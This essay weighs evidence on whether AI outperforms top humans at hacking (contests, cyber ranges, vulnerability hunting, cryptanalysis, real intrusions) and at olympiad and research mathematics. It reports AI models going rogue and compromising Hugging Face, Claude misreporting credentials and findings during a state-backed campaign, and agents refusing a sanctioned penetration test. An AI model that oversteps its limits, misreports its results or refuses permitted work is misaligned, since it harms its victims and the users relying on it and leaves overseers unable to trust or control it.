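The organisers invented much of what the teams had to attack and defend. These inventions included a custom computer architecture and a programming language made of bird emojis, so neither people nor models could rely on having seen them before. Other challenges used real but very old software, such as the 1994 version of the Netscape browser.

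The top three teams all included students or alumni of Georgia Tech, so none of them was an AI working alone. The university's account doesn't mention any autonomous entrant. The teams did use AI, and Kim (2026), in *What the "Hacking Olympics" DEF CON 2026 Showed*, treats skill in using it as the new competitive edge. Blue Water's victory therefore shows how good the best combination of people and AI is, but it can't show whether the people in that combination were better than the AI.

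The team with the best recent record was also missing, because it had designed the contest and was organising it. The team, which calls itself the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, had won the previous four finals under another name.

Even this final tests more than hacking skill. Debono complains that in attack-defence contests, preparation and clever use of the scoring rules often matter more than who is best at finding flaws. In the 2026 final, a new rule gave a team some of its points back if it recovered its stolen flags from recorded network traffic. One of Blue Water's members built and maintained a service to handle this. An AI that was very good at finding flaws could lose points by overlooking such a rule, although one that wrote software quickly might gain from it.

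### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts when AISI first tested it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed them in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial site. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

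With only ten attempts each, these rates are uncertain, and three successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. But even one success shows that a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks the models would probably have done better with more.

The comparison with people is weaker, because twenty hours is an estimate of how long an expert would need and doesn't measure how often an expert would succeed. A good human attacker with enough time might succeed on nearly every attempt, because the range has no active defences. If so, a model that succeeds six times in ten is less reliable than the expert, although it may be much cheaper. AISI could test this by asking several outstanding hackers to attempt the same range with the same starting information.

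It matters a lot that AISI's simulated networks have no defenders. In a real company, monitoring software or security staff may notice strange activity and shut the intruder out. A failed attempt on a simulated network only uses computation, but on a defended network it can warn the defenders and make the next attempt harder. An attacker therefore can't count on ten fresh tries, and a patient human who avoids attention might do better than a model that tries everything. AISI's networks are also small, and the model starts with access to them, so it doesn't have to break in.

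AI can probably get past some real defences. OpenAI models reportedly compromised Hugging Face, which was presumably trying to keep intruders out. But one case doesn't show how often a model would succeed, or whether the best human attackers would do better against the same company. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges, which would make both questions easier to answer.

### How long a hacking task can AI complete?

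AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using the same general method as METR uses for software, but it concentrates on the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. Each task is self-contained and requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends.

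The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The 4.7-month estimate is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates from METR's data on software tasks over roughly the same period. Rapid progress is therefore much better established than the exact horizon of any recent model.

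The horizon is uncertain because the tasks are now almost too easy for the models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more, so a model could solve all six and still fail more than a third of similar tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

The limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the maximum budget on the ranges. AISI keeps the limit low so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker could do by paying for more computation. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers the scores further.

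The human times have weaknesses too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It has only a few measured times for the six longest tasks. The experts also weren't necessarily the best hackers in the world, who might finish a 12-hour task in three hours or solve tasks that most experts never could.

The best models of early 2026 could do almost any self-contained hacking task in AISI's collection, including ones that take an expert more than a working day. That's well above what the average professional could do in an hour or two. To show that AI is better than the best hackers, AISI would need tasks that most experts fail.

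Newer models have since done better on at least one hacking skill, working out what a compiled program does. GPT-6 Astra's four-attempt score on SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, is close to the maximum. The scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore best read as a minimum for what AI can do in December 2026. A skill test still leaves out much of what makes DEF CON hard, such as choosing which of many programs to attack while eleven other teams attack yours.

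### What result would settle the contest question?

The most convincing result would be an autonomous AI beating all the finalists at DEF CON, after its developer had announced the entry and published the computing budget. A second win the following year would remove most remaining doubt. No AI is known to have done this even once. Codegate came closest in its design. Its organisers put an autonomous system on the same scoreboard as the human teams for the same 24 hours, and the AI finished 18th of 21.

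Beating teams that use AI is a stricter test than the claim needs. If Blue Water used the same model as its autonomous opponent, the AI would have to beat a copy of itself working with some of the best hackers in the world. Competing against teams without AI would be a fairer test of whether AI is better than people.

Some contests still require people to compete without AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative AI, including autocomplete, because improving one's AI agents, rather than one's own skills, had become the best way to win. An organiser could let an autonomous AI play such a contest as an unranked guest. The contest would be better held in one room, as Debono also suggests, because a ban is hard to enforce online.

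Debono also proposes head-to-head matches in which players share their screens and the first to solve a challenge wins. If an AI played a long series of these against the strongest individuals, researchers could finally compare it with the best hacker as well as the best team.

DEF CON already has some of the equipment for this. At the 2026 conference, AI Village ran a separate event, *HalCTF*, in which autonomous agents competed only against each other. Once a run began, each agent chose its own actions and sent its requests to a central model service, which makes it easier to keep resources equal. To compare agents with humans, the organisers would have to add human competitors.

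A contest win wouldn't show that AI is the better attacker against a company that is watching its network. To show that, the best human attackers and an AI would have to attack the same defended test network, with a new group of defenders each time who didn't know whether they faced a human or an AI. The organisers would then count how often each attacker reached its target before the defenders shut it out.

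## What do flaws found in real software show about AI's hacking ability?

AI can find very large numbers of serious flaws in widely used software, including some that people had missed for decades. This doesn't yet show that AI is better at finding flaws than the best hackers, because nobody has paid a team of outstanding hackers to search the same code with the same budget. Finding a flaw is also only the first step towards breaking into a system.

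### From a bug to a break-in

Suppose a photo viewer crashes when it opens a certain file. The crash is a suspected bug. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability when somebody reproduces it and shows that an outsider could use it to do harm. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability, for example to take control of the program. For an intrusion, the attacker must also get the exploit to a machine that an organisation uses and reach something valuable before anyone notices.

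An AI that is good at finding flaws may still be bad at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser, but when Anthropic asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released about two months later, produced 181 working exploits in the same test. Even those wouldn't have been enough for an intrusion, because the test left out some of the browser's defences.

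A successful intrusion is also weak evidence of skill at finding new flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that most real attackers rely on methods such as using stolen passwords, deceiving employees, and exploiting known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

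According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The systems also found 18 real flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026).

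DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task makes finding flaws look cheaper than it was. A "success" could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these, so one flaw could produce several successes for each team. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws. One team working alone would probably have spent less per flaw, since the seven teams often found the same ones.

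Fuzzing, a method that long predates language models, could have found many of the planted flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer and it found 34 of the 63 flaws, though they made this easier by pointing it at the parts of each project that contained a flaw. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues give the language models most of the credit for these.

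The scores also depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place, but the second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through the contest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system that used only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Repairs were harder to judge than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues asked the coding agent Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, to patch each flaw, and gave it the inputs that triggered the flaw. Of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers judged 20 to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

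No human team took part in the final, so it shows only how the seven systems compared with each other. The systems also used models that are now more than a year old.

### What AI found in 2026

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access so they could look for flaws in important software. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and these partners soon identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

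Anthropic publishes more detailed numbers for its own search of open-source software. These cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models up to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

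The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The rate was 91% in May, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities* (2026), so accuracy didn't fall as the number of reviews more than tripled. But we can't assume that 94% of the other 31,590 findings are real. Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample. The firms also count a flaw as valid if somebody has already reported it, or if it is real but too minor for the maintainers to fix.

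It is less clear how many of the flaws the maintainers themselves have confirmed. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer responded to the report. The 629 patches are better evidence, since people rarely fix a problem they don't think is real. They cover only 12% of the reported flaws, but patches take a long time to write, so the share will probably rise.

The affected software includes the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL, all very widely used. The oldest flaw that Anthropic described in April was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

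Google and OpenAI had published smaller counts the year before. Google reported the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep in August 2025, and OpenAI's Aardvark had found ten with official identification numbers by that October.

People still do much of the work around these discoveries. Anthropic's staff decide which findings to check first, and six outside firms reproduce the flaws, rate their severity and write reports. Anthropic says this human review is what limits how many flaws it can disclose. The confirmed total is therefore the joint work of the model and several teams of professionals, though the need for review doesn't make the model worse at finding flaws.

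The reports also create work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. If 6% of those were false, maintainers would have had to investigate about 190 problems that didn't exist. A less careful sender could waste far more of their time.

### Why bigger counts don't prove greater skill

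The number of flaws a searcher finds depends on how much code it searches and how much money it spends. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $20,000 is a more accurate measure of what it cost to find.

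$20,000 would pay a professional security tester for about eight weeks of work at $60 an hour, a typical rate. A very good hacker might or might not have found the OpenBSD flaw in that time. Many people had read that code over 27 years, but few of them were paid to look for flaws in that part of it.

A selection effect also favours AI. People have searched popular software for decades, and maintainers have fixed most of the flaws they found, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones that people missed. If an AI finds a hundred of these, we still don't learn how many of the earlier flaws it would have missed. To find out, somebody could let AI search new software first and then ask excellent hackers to look for any flaws it missed.

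Bug-bounty rankings seem to compare AI directly with human hackers. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products, and platforms such as HackerOne rank them by results. In June 2025 an AI system from the startup XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard after submitting about 1,060 reports, which XBOW's employees checked before submission.

This was a real achievement, because reports counted only if companies accepted them. But a bounty ranking rewards volume, and a company can run its AI on hundreds of targets at once, while one person has to choose a few. The best human hackers may prefer private work, or spend three months on a single flaw worth more than a hundred ordinary ones. The ranking doesn't adjust for hours or money, so first place shows that XBOW was productive but is little evidence of whether it could find the hardest flaws.

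### Ten professionals and an AI on one network

The closest thing to a fair trial took place on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for flaws in it. They gave several AI agents the same task and counted only the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, an agent system they had built themselves.

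The researchers scored each participant by adding up points for every valid flaw:

S = Σ (T_i + W_i)

Here W_i is the severity of flaw i, from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and T_i is its technical complexity. T_i depends on D_i, the difficulty of detecting the flaw, and E_i, the difficulty of exploiting it. It equals D_i + E_i if the participant exploited the flaw, and D_i − 0.2E_i if they only verified that it was there. Participants therefore score higher for exploiting a flaw than for only verifying it.

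The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. It had the second-highest score for severity and the third-highest for complexity, and a professional had the highest score on each. Nine of its eleven reports were valid, while most of the professionals made no false reports.

The software around the models, called a scaffold, mattered a lot. The other version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 and beat half of the ten professionals, but GPT-5 in a simpler scaffold did worse than all of them. Two other agent systems refused the task.

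The ten professionals found 49 different flaws in total, most of which only one or two people noticed. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten found, because it had trouble using a graphical interface. It also found a flaw on an older machine that every human gave up on when their browser wouldn't load the page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main weakness was not knowing where to look.

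This is a good study, but its main limitation now is that ARTEMIS used models from 2025. A repeat with the best models of December 2026 might well put AI first, but only among ten recruits, who are unlikely to include the world's best hackers. Ten hours is also short, since professional tests usually take one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the trial and let through activity they would normally have blocked.

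### A matched trial

A conclusive trial would give the best available AI and a team of outstanding hackers the same software and the same amount of time to search it for flaws. The organisers could choose about twenty widely used projects and use a fixed, recent version of each. They should plant some new flaws so that they can count how many of those each side misses, but most of the score should come from flaws that were already in the software. The hackers could use fuzzers and other ordinary tools, but no language models.

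Equal budgets are harder to arrange than equal time. Each AI Cyber Challenge team could spend up to $135,000 in six days. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 2,250 hours of work, or about 47 people working eight hours a day. The best hackers charge much more, so the same money might pay for only ten. Those ten would be a sensible opponent, although experts might be better suited to a longer trial with fewer people.

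Each side would have to check its own findings before submitting them, and would lose points for false reports. An editor would then rewrite every report in the same style, and the maintainers would judge each flaw's severity without knowing who found it. Otherwise, maintainers who dislike AI reports might mark them down, and a model's polished writing might make a minor flaw look serious.

The organisers could also estimate how many real flaws neither side found. If the humans find h flaws, the AI finds a, and b appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

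N ≈ (h × a) / b

For example, if the humans find 40 flaws, the AI finds 60, and 20 of the flaws are found by both, the software probably contains about 120. The AI would then have found half of them and the humans a third. The true total is likely to be higher, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance. But even a rough total would show whether the AI had found nearly everything or just more than the humans had.

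Anthropic already publishes a coded fingerprint of many of its findings before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later check that it didn't alter them. Both sides in such a trial would need to do the same to prove what they had found before the deadline.

### Breaking codes

Some of the most advanced security research involves trying to break the mathematics that protects data, rather than looking for mistakes in a program. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that this field suits AI unusually well because its goals are exact and a computer can immediately test whether an attack works. It adds that language models still get stuck on hard problems without purpose-built software around them.

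In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, a system that many computers use to sign and encrypt data. An RSA key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the primes. The weaknesses concern keys of 1,024 bits, or about 300 digits. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the 2,048-bit keys in common use today remain secure.

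One part of this work allows a rare comparison between AI and people on the same problem. In September an academic group forged a signature for a 1,024-bit test key without working out its secret primes (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, 2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Four Billion Requests for a Single Forgery* that two DeepMind agents repeated the calculation with the same key and algorithm. The academics used the equivalent of one processor core running for 1,380 years, and the agents used 391 years. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments, and fixed their own bugs.

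The agents finished in under four days, compared with five months for the academics, but the agents had up to 300,000 processor cores. The 3.5-fold saving in computation is therefore the fairer measure. Most of that saving came from better code and organisation, not from a new way to attack RSA. The agents also had the academics' example to follow, and they attacked a simulated signing device, whereas the academics had attacked a real one. This looks like excellent engineering that improved on an expert team's first attempt.

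DeepMind's more original results are still theoretical. One method should reduce the work needed for certain harder forgeries by a factor of about 1,600 compared with the best earlier method. Another should reduce the work of breaking each additional key by a factor of about 30 when an attacker wants to break many. Nobody has run either method on keys of realistic size.

People guided DeepMind's RSA-1024 research throughout. WATTBA's *DeepMind: AI Agents Find Two Weak Spots in Outdated RSA-1024 Encryption* (2026) names two DeepMind researchers who led it and two outside cryptographers, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, who worked with them. We can't tell how far the agents would have got without these four people.

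An earlier result from Anthropic needed much less expert help. In July 2026 Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* reports that the person running the experiment had no particular expertise in the subject and contributed only project management. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours and used around $100,000 of computing.

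Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without breaking it. The attack roughly halves its effective key strength, and for the smallest test version it reduces the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from a US government competition to choose new standards. The attack is probably the best evidence that AI can match leading security researchers, because experts had tried to break HAWK and had good reason to want to. But HAWK is only one scheme, and we don't know how many others the model tried and failed to break.

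Bigger results may be coming. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes claims that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence of this as of 5 December. US agencies have said that AI companies disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in current use, but the agencies didn't say which cryptography and saw no immediate, widespread threat.

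### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

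That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, and the remaining 10–20% may have included the hardest parts. People chose the targets and decided when to move to the next stage. Claude also made mistakes that a good human hacker wouldn't. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

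By May 2026 attackers were using AI to find new flaws as well. *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* (Curry, 2026) describes the first case Google had observed of a hacking group using an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* adds that the group used a language model to find the flaw, which was in a widely used tool for administering websites.

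The compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved more autonomy than either of these cases. SecurityWeek reported that, according to OpenAI, the company's own models had gone rogue, so no criminal group was choosing the target or approving each step. AI has therefore completed every stage up to a real intrusion at least once without a human attacker in charge, which many people would have thought unlikely when Steinhardt made the 2023 forecast.

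We can't tell from these cases whether AI is better at breaking in than the best human hackers. We know about them because somebody detected or disclosed them, and the most skilful intruders, human or AI, are the least likely to be caught. Only the November 2025 report gives a number of targets, roughly 30 organisations, and nobody knows how many of them an elite human team would have got into.

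## What do olympiads and problem sets with known answers show about AI's mathematical ability?

AI now matches the best school students at mathematics olympiads, and it can answer most of the questions in one of the hardest research-level problem sets. Neither result shows that AI is better than the best mathematicians, because they are too old to enter the olympiads, and a problem set can only have an answer key if a person has already worked out the answers.

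### A contest for school students

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) exists to discover and encourage gifted young people. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country may send up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and still at school. They work alone, without books or calculators, for four and a half hours on each of two days. Each day's paper has three problems, which require no university mathematics but are extremely hard.

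Contestants must write proofs, and each problem is worth up to seven points. Each country's team leaders mark their own students' work, while coordinators appointed by the host mark it independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. About one contestant in twelve receives a gold medal.

This is a careful way to mark proofs, but almost no professional mathematicians take part in the contest, so we don't know how the world's best would do on the same papers. Some might do badly, because olympiad problems reward quick tricks that many professionals haven't practised since they were teenagers.

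### Gold-medal scores in 2025

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal. But experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Gemini scored 35 a year later. It read the original problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit.

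An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, but OpenAI hadn't entered the competition. Former IMO medallists marked that model's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), while IMO coordinators marked Gemini's using the same criteria as for students. The IMO confirmed that Gemini's answers were correct, but it didn't check the system or how Google had run it.

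Some people in the olympiad community disliked how companies described this marking. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objects to the phrase "officially graded", because having a few coordinators check some solutions is very different from the IMO's full process. It also argues that somebody outside the AI companies should set the conditions. That seems right, though nobody has found a mistake in the solutions that earned the 35 points.

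Five students scored 42 that year, so AI was still behind the best students. Publicly available models were much further behind. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contest problems, found that they all scored below 40%.

### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad took place in Shanghai in July. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, 666 students took part and seven scored the maximum of 42 points. A gold medal required 29.

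Two Chinese companies also announced perfect scores of 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, achieved this with its model dots-note-3.0. Huawei announced the same result for its system, Celia. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says it sent its proofs to the IMO's organisers for marking and that nobody was allowed to help the model.

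Other systems got full marks outside the competition:

- **Claude Fable 5.** *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models whose training had ended before the problems came out. A proof earned the full seven marks only if it was complete, and none if it left an essential step unproved. A different AI model checked each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to complete the contest in both of the agent scaffolds tested.
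- **Claude Opus 5.** MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained* reports a score of 42 without a scaffold or outside tools.
- **Kimi K3.** Anyone can download this Chinese model. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks for it in a scaffold that reviews and revises its solutions over several sessions.

AI has gone from 28 points to 42 at the IMO in two years, and systems from several developers can now score 42. That is the maximum, and seven teenagers also reached it, so the IMO can no longer show whether AI is ahead of the best contestants. The exam also has only six problems, so a system that fails on more than a third of such problems could still have a 5% chance of solving them all.

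### How Nvidia's system found its proofs

Nvidia's official entry scored only 30, but its developers published far more about their methods. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the ordinary release of Nvidia's model Nemotron 3 Ultra with two versions trained further on olympiad proofs. For one of those two versions, more than half of the additional training examples taught it to judge proofs rather than write them.

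The system had no internet access, calculator or formal proof checker. It worked on each problem as follows:

1. The three versions wrote 384 attempted proofs between them, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies, such as looking for a counterexample or proving smaller results first.
2. The two specially trained versions judged every proof eight times each. They gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with small gaps and 0 for a seriously flawed one. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1.
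3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, attached the judges' criticisms, and had the three versions write 192 revised proofs. It could repeat this until it had completed eight rounds.
4. The system chose among the finalists by having the three versions mark each one 48 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. It submitted the proof with the highest average.

Requiring all 16 judgments to agree made the system cautious. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs from practice problems, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. The rule accepted about 1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. That trade is sensible because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, whereas a correct proof that is rejected can still be revised.

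IMO graders marked the six submitted proofs:

| Problem | Marks | GPU-hours until the submitted proof was ready | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The marks Nvidia's system got look very much like a human contestant's. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) show that one British gold medallist got the same mark as the system on every problem except the third, where the student scored 0.

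The system's own judges gave the six proofs about 32 points, two more than the IMO did. The jury of other companies' models made the same mistake, and both errors came entirely from Problems 3 and 6. A perfect score claimed outside the competition could therefore be a little too high if only AI models have marked the proofs, and the errors are most likely on the problems that separate a gold medal from full marks.

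### What did 4,800 GPU-hours buy?

Nvidia's system and the students each had nine hours, but the system used an average of more than 500 chips and produced 2.31 billion tokens. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Nvidia's programming run, the run would cost about $24,000.

For $24,000, Nvidia could have paid 44 past medallists $60 an hour to sit both papers. By pooling their answers, they would very probably have scored 42, so the system would lose a contest with equal budgets. It also lost to the best students, who had the same amount of time and no budget. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for the American team shows a student in 13th place with 37 points, seven more than Nvidia's system.

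The system had its four complete proofs within 76 minutes of the start of each session, and all six submissions within 100 minutes. It then used more than two-thirds of its GPU-hours without gaining another mark. The researchers let it continue after the contest, and after nearly eight and a half hours it found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33.

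Practice problems also showed that more computation helps, but a better or different model helps more. Doubling the number of first-round attempts by one version of the model from 128 to 256 increased the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14, out of 30. Adding just 64 attempts by a differently trained version increased it to 15.

Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points more than Nvidia's system, with a limit of 256,000 output tokens per problem. If it answered each problem once, it wrote at most about 1.5 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number Nvidia's system used. The complaint that AI only competes with students by using enormous resources is therefore fair about Nvidia's run but doesn't apply to the best models.

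### Questions that a computer can mark

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, can measure higher levels of mathematical ability than the IMO because its problems go far beyond school mathematics. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 problems are research-level, and some could take an expert weeks.

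In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, using up to one million tokens per question. It must then submit a short program that outputs the answer, which is often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and nobody marks its reasoning.

Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems and keeps the rest private. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the private problems. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems in 2025, OpenAI already had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI had withheld the other 20.

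This is a serious conflict of interest, though the results don't suggest that it inflated OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen and three of the 28 that it had. If the model had learned the answers in training, we would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI had seen. The numbers are small, but OpenAI's access can't explain high scores by other companies' models.

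### From 2% to 88%

Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 2% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, although technical failures affected eight of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, and Gemini 3 Pro 19%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% by mid-June 2026, or about 36 of the 41 private problems. With only about five problems left to solve, Tier 4 can no longer do much to distinguish the best systems.

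The 88% isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, because Epoch AI had just corrected the benchmark. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

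If no model could get credit for any of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, the highest possible score would have been 62%. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% represents nine solved problems, which in that case would be about 30% of the sound ones. If it had done equally well on the corrected problems, it would also have scored about 30% on the new version.

The real effect could be larger or smaller, because Epoch AI may have marked some correct answers wrong. In January 2026, for example, it found a fault in its grading program and gave several OpenAI models credit for one more problem. Epoch AI had also increased the token limit tenfold in November 2025. Even so, these changes are unlikely to explain most of a rise from 19% to 88%. Corrections generally raised scores but barely changed the ranking of models, so the old version was better for comparing models than for measuring their ability.

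Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems with no time limit, and more than two in five still needed attention. Some of the errors were probably slips in wording rather than mathematical mistakes. But a test of this kind depends on its authors being right, which is hard to guarantee at this level of difficulty.

### How well would mathematicians do?

The main human baseline for FrontierMath is still the 2025 contest at MIT, in which the best team solved 26% of the questions and all the teams together solved 35%. The contest took place before the corrections. If some of its questions had faulty answers, teams that solved them correctly would have been marked wrong, so both figures may be too low. The teams also had only four and a half hours, while Epoch AI estimates that the harder problems take a specialist several days.

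A fair human baseline for Tier 4 would need specialists in each problem's field who hadn't written the problem. Paying two of them $100 an hour for a 40-hour week on each of the 41 private problems would cost $328,000, and a week might not be long enough. Recruiting 82 suitable people would probably be harder than raising the money.

It's very unlikely that such a trial would find anyone who could solve 36 of the problems, even in a year, because they cover most major branches of modern mathematics. Claude Fable 5 is therefore probably superhuman in breadth, in the strict sense that no individual could match its score. But each problem's author can presumably solve it, so a team of all these authors would score close to 100%. This means even a perfect score couldn't put AI ahead of mathematicians as a group.

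### What a correct answer leaves out

A model can get a FrontierMath problem right without being able to prove its answer. Suppose a question asks how many objects of some kind exist for n = 1,000. A model might count them by computer for small values of n, notice a pattern and extrapolate. If the pattern holds, the answer is marked correct. A mathematician who did the same would have only a conjecture and would still need to prove it.

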